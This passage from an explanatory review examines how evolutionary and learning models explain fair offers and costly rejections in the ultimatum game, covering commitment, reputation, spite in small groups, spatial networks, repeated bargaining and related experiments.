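Nowak and colleagues allow only strategies with p + q ≤ 1. They argue that a player who expects at least q as responder should not settle for less than q as proposer (1 − p ≥ q). They acknowledge that removing this limit changes the outcome. If proposers know each responder's threshold perfectly, the responder effectively makes the offer, and evolution leads towards p = q = 1, where the responder takes almost everything.

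The minigame explains this escalation. With full information, the fair type wins in the long run whatever the two offers are, even if h is above one half. A population used to offers of 0.5 can move to 0.6 just as it moved from 0.1 to 0.5. Each time, responders who insist on more receive more, because proposers would rather keep a small share than nothing.

If offers and thresholds rise together, the restriction p + q ≤ 1 stops them at exactly one half. With a lot of information, the even split therefore comes from this restriction on strategies. The simulations are good evidence that information can keep offers and thresholds from falling towards zero, but much weaker evidence that it leads to equality.

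### Commitment and visible preferences

The economist Robert Frank argued in *Passions within Reason* (1988) that emotions such as anger can benefit people by committing them to actions that are against their interests at the moment of acting. *The evolution of morality and the role of commitment* (Akdeniz and van Veelen, 2021) applies this to the ultimatum game. Suppose two players divide 4 euros in whole euros, and the proposer knows the responder would reject any offer below 2. The proposer then does best to offer 2. Rejecting an offer of 1 would cost the responder a euro, but being someone who would reject it earns the responder at least one euro more. On this view, reputation is just one way for proposers to recognise such people.

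Werner Güth and Menahem Yaari had studied a related idea, in which preferences evolve instead of fixed behaviour. Players choose what they like best, but the money they earn determines which preferences spread. If a responder dislikes unfairness enough to refuse anything below some share k, and the proposer can see this, the proposer offers k. Responders with a higher k then earn more, so with perfect visibility demands again keep rising. If the proposer cannot see k, it falls, as thresholds do in the models without information.

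In their review of the evolutionary models, Akdeniz and van Veelen generalize this into a model that covers everything between these extremes. Each player has three traits: the offer they make when they know nothing about the responder, the most they will offer to match a known threshold, and their own threshold as responder. Proposers observe the responder's threshold with a fixed probability. They may raise their offer to match it, whereas proposers in the simulations from 2000 could only lower theirs. There is no limit on p + q and no testing, and mutation is local. When the probability of observation is zero, the model reduces to their version of the model of Rand, Tarnita and colleagues.

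They vary the probability of observation from 0 to 1, with a mutation rate of 0.01 and a selection strength of 1. At 0, thresholds and offers are low, and the maximum has no effect and drifts around one half. As observation becomes more likely, average thresholds rise. Offers to unobserved responders rise too, because the population often rejects low offers. Up to a probability of 0.7, the average offer to unobserved responders is always above the average threshold. From 0.8 onwards, proposers rarely need that offer, so selection on it weakens and it sometimes drifts below the threshold. At 1, the outcome mirrors the one without information, and responders get most of the sum.

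Partial observation can therefore raise offers even to responders the proposer knows nothing about. This matters for experiments, because people make substantial offers to anonymous strangers. Rejecters also have a real advantage in this model, which they lack in models based only on errors. Akdeniz and van Veelen conclude that the thresholds people choose in experiments do not rule out an explanation based on commitment.

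The model does not explain why people settle near an even split, since the outcome depends on how often proposers observe thresholds, and that probability is an assumption. Akdeniz and van Veelen expect offers not to exceed one half because the proposer moves first and can commit more easily than the responder. They describe this as a tug-of-war but do not model it. Letting responders sometimes observe what proposers are willing to offer would shift the advantage back to proposers, and one could keep adding such layers.

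Commitment also need not lead to fairness. One example in their article on morality is a mafia boss who destroys businesses that pay too little protection money. The boss gains from a reputation for doing so, but the payments make the division less equal.

### What keeps reputations honest

Proposers want to know each responder's threshold, the lowest offer that responder will accept, and demanding responders want them to know it. Responders who would accept very little want to hide it. Akdeniz and van Veelen argue that because these interests partly align, it is plausible that some information gets through. But they note that the probability of observing a threshold should itself evolve, and their model holds it fixed.

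A responder does best by looking demanding and accepting everything. In a population of committed responders and proposers who match their demands, such a pretender would get the same high offers and also keep the low offers made by mistake, which committed responders reject. As pretenders become more common, looking demanding becomes a less reliable sign of commitment, and proposers stop responding to it. But a population without committed responders is not stable either, since a responder whom proposers can reliably recognise as committed would gain. Akdeniz and van Veelen therefore expect a permanent contest between proposers, committed responders and pretenders instead of a settled equilibrium.

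A record of actual decisions is harder to fake than an expression or a threat, because a pretender has to turn down as much money as a genuine rejecter to build a record of rejections. But a player who could tell when others were watching would reject low offers in public and accept them in private, and would earn more than someone who always rejects them. In the simulations of Nowak and colleagues, responders cannot do this because each uses the same threshold in every game.

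Proposers may also learn the record from other people. Fehr and Fischbacher (2003), in *The nature of human altruism*, point out that people can use language to lie as well as to tell the truth, and ask what keeps reputations reasonably accurate. The models here do not address that question, because their information is sometimes missing but never false. False reports could do harm whether they describe a rejecter as an accepter or an accepter as a rejecter. For example, if proposers often heard that a rejecter had accepted a low offer, rejecting would no longer secure better offers.

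Another difficulty is that everyone in these models plays whomever they meet. If proposers could choose their partners, they would prefer responders who accept low offers, and a responder known to reject them might receive no offers at all. Akdeniz and van Veelen mention this preference, which limits the argument to situations in which the proposer cannot easily find another responder.

### Experiments that reveal responders' decisions

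Fehr and Fischbacher tested whether people use the chance to build a reputation. Participants divided 10 units of money in ten successive games, and proposers met a new responder each time. In only one of two conditions, proposers learned how their current responder had behaved in earlier games. In every game, the responder stated the smallest amount they would accept. Participants played both conditions, in varying order.

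Without reputation, the average threshold was about 3 units. When participants moved to the condition with reputation, it rose immediately to more than 4. Participants who played in the opposite order lowered their thresholds as soon as the information disappeared. Of the 94 responders, 82 percent had a higher average threshold when proposers could see their record, and the rest kept theirs roughly constant. The higher thresholds forced proposers to offer more.

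A responder who refuses 3 units with nine games left recovers the loss if later offers rise by a third of a unit on average. The speed of the change suggests that people saw this immediately, so the experiment tests strategic understanding more than slow evolution. The experiment supports the assumption that visible decisions make rejection more attractive, but not the simulations' assumption that thresholds are fixed traits.

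A rejection can also help responders who were not involved. Abbink, Sadrieh and Zamir (2002), in *Fairness, Public Good, and Emotional Aspects of Punishment Behavior*, ran a minigame over eight rounds. Proposers learned how responders had reacted in one treatment but not in the other. Responders rejected many unfair offers even when proposers could not find out, and more when they could. Abbink and colleagues interpret the difference as investment in a group reputation for toughness, which teaches proposers to offer more. In a separate experiment by Fehr and Fischbacher with ten proposers, those whose offer had just been rejected raised their next offer, made to a different responder, by 7 percent of the sum.

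This group effect differs from the mechanism of Nowak and colleagues because acceptors share the benefit without giving up any low offers. Rejecters gain an advantage over the acceptors around them only when proposers have information about individuals.

*Commitment in sequential bargaining* (2026) reports experiments in which players could commit in advance. In late rounds, pairs with this option lost almost no money to failed deals, while pairs in the standard ultimatum game still lost a significant amount. But the two sides' payoffs did not differ in the way theory predicts, and in one version proposers committed even though they could not benefit. Reciprocity and a concern for equal opportunity fit the results better than a purely strategic use of commitment.

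Reputation doesn't explain why the average threshold was still about 3 units in Fehr and Fischbacher's anonymous condition. One possible explanation is that people carry over habits from daily life, where others usually find out what they accepted. Fehr and Fischbacher doubt this, because the same people adjusted their thresholds as soon as the information changed, so they evidently knew when reputation mattered. Akdeniz and van Veelen instead interpret the result to mean that some responders are really committed to rejecting low offers, while others exaggerate their toughness when proposers are watching, which is worthwhile only if proposers believe that some toughness is real.

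Akdeniz and van Veelen's reading requires that proposers can sometimes recognise people committed to rejecting unfair offers without a record of past games. They cite an experiment by van Leeuwen and colleagues in which participants saw only photographs of minigame players, taken before the game, and guessed better than chance who had rejected an unfair offer.

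## Small groups, neighbours and spiteful rejection

A responder known for rejecting low offers benefits by getting better offers later. Evolution can also favour rejection when no later offers follow, because it depends on a player's payoff relative to competitors' payoffs. When a responder rejects a low offer, the proposer loses more than the responder does, so the responder gains on the proposer if the two compete to leave offspring or attract imitators. Biologists call behaviour that harms others without directly benefiting the actor *spite*.

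### The 1/N rule

The responder gains on the proposer but falls behind everyone else, so the balance depends on the number of competitors. In a group of N players, a rejection costs the responder l and destroys the whole sum of 1, which lowers the group's average payoff by 1/N. The responder gains relative to the average if

l < 1/N.

Adding up a full round gives the same rule. Suppose that each player meets each of the others in both roles and that every proposer offers l. As responder, an accepter collects (N − 1)l and a rejecter collects nothing. As proposer, a rejecter does better, because nobody plays against themselves and a rejecter therefore faces one more accepter, worth 1 − l. A rejecter ends the round ahead of an accepter by

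(1 − l) − (N − 1)l = 1 − Nl,

however many rejecters the group already has.

| Group size N | Offers worth rejecting | Rejecter's lead if everyone offers 0.1 | Rejecter's lead if everyone offers 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | below 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| 5 | below 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| 10 | below 0.1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 100 | below 0.01 | −9 | −4 |

In a group of five where everyone offers 0.1, a lone rejecter gives up 0.4 by refusing four offers, and each of the other members loses 0.9 as a proposer. In a group of 100, the rejecter gives up 9.9, but the others still lose only 0.9 each. This probably explains why Page and Nowak expect offers in a well-mixed population to fall only to about one divided by the population size.

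N is the number of players who compete with one another, which may be larger than the number who bargain with one another. If ten people bargain among themselves but compete with a thousand others, each rejection lowers the average payoff of the responder's competitors by only about a thousandth, so rejecting an offer of 0.05 no longer raises the responder's payoff relative to theirs.

### A taste for revenge

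Huck and Oechssler (1998), in *The Indirect Evolutionary Approach To Explaining Fair Allocations*, use this effect to explain why people might enjoy rejecting unfair offers. In their minigame, the proposer offers either half or a very small amount l. One type of player cares only about money. The other, the revengeful type, enjoys rejecting l enough to turn it down, but only money determines which type spreads. Preferences affect only how players respond to offers, so as proposers both types make whichever offer earns more. Proposers know how many revengeful players the group contains but not who they are, whereas proposers in Güth and Yaari's model could recognise individuals.

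In a group of ten with l = 0.05, everyone offers 0.05 while few members are revengeful, and a revengeful player ends each round 0.5 ahead of a money-minded one. The number of revengeful players therefore grows until there are six. Every proposer then does best to offer half, rejections stop, and the two types earn the same. If chance lowers the number of revengeful players again, low offers and the advantage of rejecting them return. In the large populations of the minigame, by contrast, low offers reduce the share of rejecters.

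Huck and Oechssler extend this to a population of any size, divided into separate groups. Successful groups grow and split when they reach a maximum size, and occasional mutations change a player's type or group. If the maximum size is below 1/l, where l is the low offer as a share of the sum, nearly all offers are fair in the long run. For a low offer of 1 percent, this means groups of up to 99 people. If the maximum size is larger, fair groups and selfish groups can both persist.

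The result is the opposite when strategies evolve instead of preferences. Fair groups then decay into selfish ones, as in the minigame. A selfish group becomes fair again only if a spiteful mutant spreads in it, followed by a mutant who offers half. When preferences evolve, the second mutation is unnecessary, because proposers raise their offers as soon as enough responders would reject low ones. The result for evolving preferences therefore depends on proposers knowing their group and adjusting their offers to it.

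This result also depends on there being only two possible offers. If proposers in the group of ten could offer 0.2, a player who rejected that amount would give up 1.8 per round and reduce each of the others' payoffs by only 0.8. Selection would therefore act against rejecting 0.2, and offers would probably settle a little above 0.1. The 1/N rule alone can protect an even split only if no offers between 1/N and one half are available.

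Competition between groups is a further difficulty. In the group of ten, a lone revengeful player earns 8.55 per round and the others earn 8.05, but members of an undisturbed selfish group earn 9. Huck and Oechssler compare payoffs across the whole population, so the whole group with the revengeful player is at a disadvantage. Their theorem still holds because it assumes only that types with higher payoffs grow at least as fast as types with lower payoffs, and the proof counts the mutations a change requires without considering how likely the intermediate steps are. Strong competition between groups could make the change very slow. The argument is most convincing for very small offers in groups whose members compete mainly with each other.

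### Clusters of neighbours

Spatial models place players on a ring or grid, where they play and compete only with their neighbours. Imagine a ring on which a cluster of fair players borders a cluster of selfish ones. The fair player at the border earns 1 from the fair neighbour and 1 − h from the selfish one. The selfish player at the border earns 1 from one side and h from the other. The fair player is ahead when

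2 − h > 1 + h, or h < 1/2.

With h = 0.4, a fair player at the border earns 1.6 and a selfish one earns 1.4. In a well-mixed population, fair players spread against selfish ones only if their share exceeds h. On the ring, a small cluster of fair players can expand however rare they are overall, because each player at the border has one neighbour of each type and the risk-dominant strategy therefore wins.

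Rejection determines which cluster expands. A lenient player at the border, with l = 0.1, would earn 1.7 and the selfish neighbour 2.3, so the selfish cluster would expand. Rejecting the low offer lowers the border player's payoff by 0.1 and the neighbour's by 0.9, so the border player comes out ahead. Two neighbours competing at a border are like a group of two, where rejecting any offer below one half improves a player's payoff relative to the other's.

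Page, Nowak and Sigmund introduced the spatial ultimatum game in 2000. *The spatial Ultimatum game revisited* (Iranzo, Román and Sánchez, 2011) describes their model, in which neighbours compete to take over each player's place and succeed with probability proportional to their payoffs. Offers settled at about 34 percent of the sum on both a ring and a grid, while a well-mixed population moved to the selfish outcome. The simple border calculation would allow offers up to one half, but they probably stop lower because thresholds can vary separately from offers, so lenient players can weaken a cluster from within.

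Killingback and Studer (2001) found a similar result for a generalisation of the game in which two players collaborate and then divide the proceeds. According to *More Than Opinions* (Krakovská and Hanel, 2025), the player with the higher dominance rank proposed in these simulations, and players of equal rank did not play. The outcome varied with the range of ranks, the payoff function and whether players lived on a grid or all met one another.

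Szolnoki, Perc and Szabó (2012), in *Accuracy in strategy imitations promotes the evolution of fairness*, divided the range of offers and the range of thresholds into equal intervals, so that a player's strategy is a pair of intervals. Players on a square grid play their four nearest neighbours in both roles. A random player x then tries to pass on its strategy to a random neighbour y, and succeeds with probability

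1 / (1 + exp[(U_y − U_x)/K]),

where U is a player's total payoff and K = 0.1 measures how much chance matters. If x is ahead by 0.2, it succeeds about 88 percent of the time. The neighbour copies the intervals but draws new exact values within them.

With three or five intervals, two strategies coexist. Both accept offers in the lowest interval, and one of them offers an amount in the next interval up. With more intervals, a single strategy takes over the whole grid. The table gives the midpoints of the intervals that won most often.

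| Number of intervals | Winning offer | Winning threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 11 | 0.32 | 0.23 |
| 21 | 0.40 | 0.36 |
| 41 | 0.45 | 0.43 |
| 81 | 0.46 | 0.45 |
| 161 | 0.48 | 0.47 |

The winners offer one interval more than they demand. Players whose offer and threshold lie in the same interval refuse many of each other's offers, because their exact values differ, so a cluster of such players earns less. Players give up more to keep this margin when the intervals are wide. By a rough calculation, players who offer and demand one interval more than their neighbours gain on them only while offers are more than about two intervals below one half. The winning offers for 11, 21 and 41 intervals are about two intervals below one half. Rewiring 10 percent of the links to random players did not change the main results.

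Small differences within clusters also matter in the grid simulations of Iranzo and colleagues. In one version, each player demands exactly what they offer and copies the best-paid neighbour. Without randomness, clusters with different values coexist indefinitely, because players inside a cluster earn 1 from each of four neighbours and players at the border keep copying them. If copying is slightly inaccurate, players in the same cluster lose half their deals, as linked players do in a well-mixed population, and earn only about 2 in total. A lone mutant who offers and demands 0.4 among players with lower values earns 4 × 0.6 = 2.4, so its strategy spreads. Almost every version with some randomness ended with an even split.

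In *Defense mechanisms of empathetic players in the spatial ultimatum game* (2012), Szolnoki, Perc and Szabó also tie each player's offer to their acceptance threshold, but allow only a few values. These values can then spread across the grid in travelling waves, or displace one another in a cycle so that none takes over permanently.

### Fixed neighbours or few partners

A grid limits the number of partners and keeps them the same from round to round. *The effect of the topology on the spatial ultimatum game* (Kuperman and Risau Gusman, 2007) analysed these effects separately. Spatial structure mattered more, but disordered networks also gave results quite different from those of a fully connected population when each player had few neighbours.

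Simulations of small groups and networks by Iranzo and colleagues (2012) support this. Each of 2,500 players had four partners. When the program reshuffled everybody's position after every round, offers and thresholds were lower than with fixed neighbours but still far above zero. A ring without triangles, in which no two partners of a player are themselves partners, gave the same results as an ordinary ring, so the results do not depend on closed groups of partners. In networks where some players have many more partners than others, the well-connected players collect large payoffs and keep their initial strategies for a long time, which greatly slows change.

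When partners are drawn afresh each round, stable clusters cannot form, so the border argument cannot be the whole explanation. Playing only a few games per round also makes payoffs more random, which weakens selection against rejecters, much as low selection intensity does in the model of Rand, Tarnita and colleagues. It is not clear which effect matters more in these simulations.

Spite cannot explain every spatial result. *Emergent Dynamics of Fairness in the Spatial Coevolution of Proposer and Responder* (Suzuki, Okamoto and Arita, 2015) models proposers and responders as two separate species. The two do not compete, so a responder gains nothing by reducing a proposer's payoff. Local interaction still led to fairer strategies than global interaction when selection was strong, but made no significant difference when selection was weak. One possible reason is that rejection reduces the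 number of low proposers nearby, and the responder's neighbours and descendants later meet the more generous proposers who replace them.

Krakovská and Hanel found less uniform outcomes in a recent model where players age, reproduce and starve, and where relative status affects who proposes. When anyone could meet anyone, offers fell to between 3 and 9 percent. In populations that started on a ring, with eight neighbours per player, norms ranged from unfair to very generous, depending on how children joined the network and what counted as status.

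*Equal status in Ultimatum Games promotes rational sharing* reports experiments in which people with fixed neighbours played both roles at once. Having fixed neighbours led to fairer offers than in well-mixed groups, as the spatial models predict. But responders' thresholds stayed close to the selfish prediction throughout, unlike the high thresholds that drive the simulations. Proposers adjusted their offers to what their neighbours accepted.

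### Spiteful players who keep others generous

Forber and Smead (2014), in *The evolution of fairness through spite*, describe the effect of small groups more generally, in terms of *assortment*. Assortment is positive when players meet their own type more often than chance would predict, and negative when they meet other types more often. In the model, a player is paired with a different type with probability r and with a random member of the population otherwise.

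Consider a selfish population with a few spiteful players. A spiteful player earns 1 − l from each selfish opponent. A selfish player earns 1 from another selfish player, but with probability r has to meet a spiteful one and earns only l. The spiteful type therefore spreads if

1 − l > (1 − r) + rl, or r > l/(1 − l).

For l = 0.1, r must exceed 1/9. Forber and Smead note that a group of N players produces negative assortment of about 1/(N − 1), because players never meet themselves. Substituting this value for r gives l < 1/N again.

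Once spiteful players are common, low offers are often rejected and lenient players do well. With r = 0.15, h = 0.5 and l = 0.1, the two types are in balance when 54 percent of players are spiteful and 46 percent lenient. A spiteful player then meets a lenient one 54 percent of the time, earning 1.4, and earns nothing from other spiteful players, for an average of 0.756. A lenient player meets a spiteful one 61 percent of the time, earning 0.6, and earns 1 from other lenient players, which also averages 0.756. A selfish newcomer would earn 0.70 and a fair one 0.73, so neither can invade.

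In this population 46 percent of offers are even splits, although nobody is a fair type. Lenient players make all of these offers, and the spiteful players' rejections keep lenient players from losing out to those who make low offers. A fair newcomer does worse than a lenient player because it rejects the spiteful players' low offers. About a quarter of all games end in rejection.

The next table summarises 10,000 simulations for each value of r, with offers of 0.5 and 0.1 and random starting populations. In the last column, each newborn has a one in a thousand chance of being a random type.

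| r | End all selfish | End fair and lenient | End spiteful and lenient | Average share of high offers | The same with mutation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 71% | 29% | 0% | 29% | 0.1% |
| 0.10 | 59% | 27% | 14% | 34% | 6% |
| 0.15 | 0% | 27% | 73% | 61% | 47% |
| 0.30 | 0% | 24% | 76% | 44% | 27% |

Mutation removes the fair populations, as usual, but the mixture of spiteful and lenient players survives. High offers are most common at moderate values of r, since stronger negative assortment favours spiteful players, who make low offers. Positive assortment helps cooperation in many other games but has almost no effect here. Between 71 and 73 percent of populations ended up selfish at every level of positive assortment Forber and Smead tested, because two selfish players earn as much together as two fair ones.

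The assumption that r is the same for every type is hard to meet in a large population. If one player in a thousand is spiteful and every selfish player meets a spiteful one 15 percent of the time, each spiteful player must play about 150 times as many games as everyone else. This problem does not arise in a group of eight, because one spiteful member can meet all the others. In a large population, some mechanism would have to make players more likely to meet unlike partners. Forber and Smead acknowledge that real mechanisms may depend on how common each type is and may themselves evolve.

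Spiteful players can also help fair ones without assortment. Zhang and Fu (2018), in *Strategy intervention for the evolution of fairness*, study finite populations under weak selection, with an even split as the high offer. Fair and selfish players are equally successful when they are the only types. Adding lenient players gives selfish players the advantage, and then adding spiteful players restores the balance. With a low offer of 0.1, a fair player earns 0.4 less than a selfish one against a lenient opponent, and 0.4 more against a spiteful one.

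### How abruptly spite can appear

In the simulations with mutation, raising r from 0.10 to 0.15 increases the share of high offers from 6 to 47 percent. Patra, Zephania and Chakraborty (2025), in *Prejudice driven spite*, report an even sharper change in a well-mixed population without assortment. Each of the four types comes in a prejudiced and an unprejudiced version. When two prejudiced players meet, each raises a low offer by e and lowers a high threshold by e. Against an unprejudiced opponent, a prejudiced player does the reverse. Offers and thresholds always stay between l and h.

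With offers of 0.5 and 0.1, the share of spiteful players jumps when e reaches 0.2. Under strong selection in a population of 100, their share rises from close to zero to about one half, and nearly everyone becomes prejudiced. The jump is sharper in larger populations and also appears when mutations are very rare. Patra and colleagues compare it to a phase transition and warn that strong prejudice could trigger antisocial behaviour without earlier signs.

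The jump comes from a step in the payoffs. Two prejudiced spiteful players offer each other l + e and demand h − e. They therefore reach a deal only if e is at least (h − l)/2, which is 0.2 here. At e = 0.15, they offer 0.25, demand 0.35 and earn nothing from each other. At e = 0.25, they offer 0.35, demand 0.25 and share the whole sum.

Above the threshold, the rules make prejudiced spiteful players behave the same as prejudiced selfish ones. Both offer l + e to prejudiced opponents and accept everything from them, and both offer l to unprejudiced opponents and reject low offers from them. Selection therefore favours neither type, which probably explains why the spiteful share levels off near one half. Almost everyone is prejudiced by then, so almost nobody rejects an offer. In the model, a small change in how people treat their own group can abruptly change which types survive, but this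 is poor evidence that prejudice causes spiteful behaviour to spread.

Patra and colleagues also tried a version in which prejudiced players are hostile to outsiders but do not favour each other, and found no sharp rise. This fits the explanation above, because two spiteful players never make a deal without mutual favours.

### Whether this is a fair norm

Forber and Smead distinguish spite from punishment. Punishment is harm directed at people who violate an expectation, and it often gives others a reason to comply. In a population of fair and lenient players, rejections occur only when someone deviates from the high offer. In the mixture of spiteful and lenient players, low offers are common, nobody expects anything else, and the rejecters make low offers themselves. That population is stable because of the relative advantage of doing harm.

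This mixture has no fair norm on any reasonable definition, even though nearly half the offers are equal, because no player both makes equal offers and rejects unequal ones. The spiteful players' rejections also destroy about a quarter of what the group could have earned. Researchers who saw only the offers could mistake such a population for one in which about half the people care about fairness.

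It is harder to say whether the groups in Huck and Oechssler's model have a fair norm. Everyone offers half and an unfair offer would be rejected, as under such a norm. But revengeful players want fair treatment only for themselves, and proposers offer half because they fear rejection. Huck and Oechssler say that the equal split does not come from true fairness. It counts as a fair norm if people only have to follow and enforce the standard, but not if they must also accept it. Even on the weaker definition, the norm would probably fail wherever proposers did not fear rejection.

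*Fair and unfair punishers coexist in the Ultimatum Game* (Brañas-Garza, Espín and colleagues, 2014) reports two large experiments that distinguished fairness from spite by observing the same people in the dictator game, in which one player divides the money and the other cannot reject the division. Some of the people who rejected low offers in the ultimatum game divided the money fairly as dictators, while others were spiteful. A model that attributes every rejection to one of these motives therefore describes only some of the responders.

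## When a rejected offer is not the end of the bargaining

Outside the ultimatum game, refusing a low offer need not end the bargaining. A seller who turns down a low price can wait for the buyer to come back with more, or look for another buyer. Let v be how much more a responder expects to gain later by rejecting an offer than by accepting it. Rejecting an offer l then costs l − v. When v exceeds l, even a responder who cares only about money does better by rejecting, and selection no longer removes rejecters.

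Suppose that after a rejection the proposer makes another offer with probability f, and that this offer is the high one. Then v = fh, and the responder does better on average by rejecting the low offer when f is above l/h. With h = 0.5, f must be above 0.2 to justify rejecting an offer of 0.1, and above 0.8 to justify rejecting 0.4.

The second chance also helps the proposer, who now expects f(1 − h) after a rejection instead of nothing. Rejection is therefore a weaker threat, and the critical share of rejecters rises to

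(h − l)/(1 − l − f(1 − h)).

The table extends the minigame calculation to this case for h = 0.5 and l = 0.1. It is a worked example and not a published result.

| Chance f of a further offer | Responder's later gain v | Net result of rejecting 0.1 | Critical share of rejecters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −0.10 | 44% |
| 0.2 | 0.10 | 0 | 50% |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | +0.15 | 62% |
| 0.8 | 0.40 | +0.30 | 80% |
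| 1 | 0.50 | +0.40 | 100% |

If f is between 0.2 and 1, rejecting earns more than accepting, so rejecters should spread until they pass even the higher critical share. At f = 1, proposers lose nothing by trying the low offer first. These results require the second offer to be better than the first. If renewed offers average x, rejecting the low offer l earns more than accepting it only when fx is greater than l, which never happens if everybody offers l.

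### Another offer from the same proposer

Ichinose and Sayama (2014), in *Evolution of Fairness in the Not Quite Ultimatum Game*, simulated 1,000 players for 10,000 generations. Each player inherits an average offer and an average threshold, and draws the actual values for each game from a bell-shaped distribution around them. After a refusal, the same two players try again with probability f, in the same roles but with new random draws, without which the second attempt would repeat the first.

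Without second attempts, more randomness raised offers, because proposers had to guard against accidental refusals, but thresholds stayed low. Thresholds rose only when f was about 0.8 or more. The rule that fx must exceed l may explain this, because the renewed offer comes from the same proposer and is usually only a little better than the refused one. If a proposer offers 0.3 on average and happens to offer 0.25, refusing is worthwhile only when f is above 0.25/0.3, or about 0.83.

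For f between about 0.1 and 0.8, average offers fell slightly as f rose, since proposers could risk a low offer and still reach a deal later. When f was close to 1 and the draws varied widely, thresholds exceeded offers. Even at f = 0.8, a responder who refused everything would receive five offers on average. The model therefore explains high thresholds better in prolonged haggling than in near-ultimatums.

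### More rounds with the same partner

In the repeated minigame of Mandal and colleagues, the players divide a new sum in every round, and v comes from the proposer's memory. After each round the game continues with probability δ, so it lasts 1/(1 − δ) rounds on average. The two players move simultaneously, so a responder decides whether to accept a low offer before seeing the current one. Both players can react only to the other's last move. A *complier* proposer offers high if the responder demanded high in the last round, and low otherwise. A complier responder demands high after a high offer and settles for low after a low one. Compliers start high. Other players always choose high, always choose low, or do the opposite of a complier.

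The table shows average payoffs per round for h = 0.5 and l = 0.05, with the proposer's payoff first. A tough responder always demands the high offer.

| Proposer | Responder | Course of the game | δ = 0.3 | δ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complier | Complier or tough | high offers throughout | 0.50, 0.50 | 0.50, 0.50 |
| Complier | Accepts anything | one high offer, then low ones | 0.64, 0.37 | 0.91, 0.10 |
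| Always low | Complier | one refusal, then low deals | 0.29, 0.02 | 0.86, 0.05 |
| Always low | Tough | refusal in every round | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

Against a complier proposer, a responder who accepts anything loses δ(h − l) per round compared with a tough one. This loss works like the reduction a in the reputation models, except that it depends on the partner's memory, so strangers don't need to learn what the responder accepts. It disappears if proposers always offer high or always offer low, because the responder's demands then have no effect on the offers. A population of low proposers and undemanding responders is therefore stable however long the game lasts.

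Whether low offers pay depends on how long responders go on refusing them. Against complier responders, a proposer who always offers low earns δ(1 − l) on average, while a complier earns 1 − h. Mandal and colleagues find that two complier populations resist low proposers with undemanding responders only when

δ < (1 − h)/(1 − l),

which is about 0.53 here, or a little over two rounds. This limit equals one minus the critical share of rejecters. A complier responder refuses only in the first round, which carries a weight of 1 − δ in the average payoff, and that weight has to exceed the critical share. In a longer game, a single refusal costs the proposer too little.

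Tough responders make low offers unprofitable whatever the length of the game, but drift can remove them, as it can remove fair players in the single-round game. As long as all proposers are compliers, tough and complier responders earn the same, so their shares can drift. At δ = 0.9, low proposers can invade once fewer than about 42 percent of responders are tough.

Mandal and colleagues then simulated finite populations that began entirely unfair, with rare mutants drawn from the four strategies for each role. Under strong selection, longer games produced less fairness, and in large populations fairness dropped abruptly near the critical value of δ. With 50 players in each role and δ = 0.3, complier proposers were common, alongside either complier or tough responders. At δ = 0.9, complier proposers with complier responders almost disappeared, and low proposers with complier responders became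 more common. They contrast this with repeated games of cooperation, where reciprocal strategies usually need long games to be stable.

That conclusion probably depends in part on which strategies the model includes. Three of the four strategies in each role start high, so nine of the sixteen pairings open with a high offer and a high demand. At δ = 0.3, seven games in ten end after the first round. Mutation therefore produces much of the fairness in short games, as global mutation does in other models. The finding that tough responders sustain fairness in long games depends less on the choice of strategies.

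### Learning to hold out

Mandal's players inherit their strategies, but a player could also learn during the game that refusing pays. Zheng, Ou and colleagues (2026), in *A brief review of evolutionary game dynamics in the reinforcement learning paradigm*, describe a model of two players who use Q-learning, an algorithm that estimates the long-run value of each action in each situation. After a round, the estimate Q for the chosen action becomes

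(1 − α)Q + α(payoff + γ × the best estimate for the next situation).

A player with a small α gives more weight to past experience, and a player with a large γ cares more about future rewards. The two players take turns as proposer and responder, and both know what each did in the previous round. For each role, they choose a low, middle or high value, where the middle value is an even split.

Fair deals become common when α is small and γ is large. The pair first learns to avoid the combinations that lead to failed deals, then settles on either the even split or the low offer. Responders who move from a low threshold to a fair one lose some money at first, but they recover it when the proposer has to offer more.

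A responder with discount factor γ who accepts a low offer l in every round gets a total value of l/(1 − γ). One who refuses for T rounds and then receives a higher offer h in every round gets γᵀh/(1 − γ). Holding out is therefore better when γᵀ > l/h. If h = 0.5 and l = 0.1, a responder with γ = 0.9 can refuse for at most 15 rounds and still come out ahead, and one with γ = 0.5 for at most two. Holding out is worthwhile only if the proposer raises its offer within that time, so the result also depends on how the proposer learns.

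In a second model, players on a grid can raise, lower or keep their offers and thresholds, and play also becomes fairer when they value experience and future rewards. Zheng and colleagues conclude that learning alone can produce fairness without outside factors. But players in these models keep meeting the same partners, and a responder who did not could not make up for the payoff lost by refusing. According to the review, other models of limited rationality might also reproduce this behaviour, and the basic assumptions still lack direct experimental tests.

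### Rejections that let a resource recover

Rejecting an offer can also increase the sum available later. *Stochastic ultimatum game* (Patra, Mandal and Chakraborty, 2026) models a proposer who owns a renewable resource, such as a stock of fish, and a responder who has the skill to harvest it. Accepting an offer uses up some of the resource, while rejecting it lets the resource regrow. The players divide a sum of 1 when the resource is plentiful and a smaller sum n when it is depleted. They use the same kinds of strategies as in the repeated minigame, one for each state of the resource, but the responder sees the current offer before deciding.

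When the resource grew fast, a depleted stock recovered whatever the players did, and fairness was high for nearly every game length and population size. When it grew slowly, only a rejection restored the stock. In large populations, longer games then brought less fairness and, up to a point, more rejections. In long games with 100 players in each role, one common pattern was an even split when the resource was plentiful, which depleted it, followed by a rejected low offer, which restored it.

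Patra and colleagues' label for these rejections, "spiteful", doesn't fit well, because skipping a deal can benefit both players by letting the resource recover. When the resource grows slowly and the game continues almost indefinitely, a pair that splits evenly in every round gets n/2 each per round, because the resource never recovers. A pair that makes a deal only every other round gets 1/2 each per deal, or 1/4 each per round. Both players therefore earn more by skipping every second deal if n is below one half.

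A responder who would otherwise accept a low share of a depleted resource gains much more by refusing. If n = 0.5 and l = 0.05, the responder gives up 0.025 and can expect half of a full sum if the game continues. This assumes that the proposer offers a fair split once the resource has recovered, so regrowth alone does not provide v.

### Looking for another partner

A responder who can leave does not need the proposer to change. André and Baumard published two models in which responders can leave in 2011. *Evolution of equal division among unequal partners* (Debove, Baumard and André, 2015) summarises them and adds differences in strength between partners.

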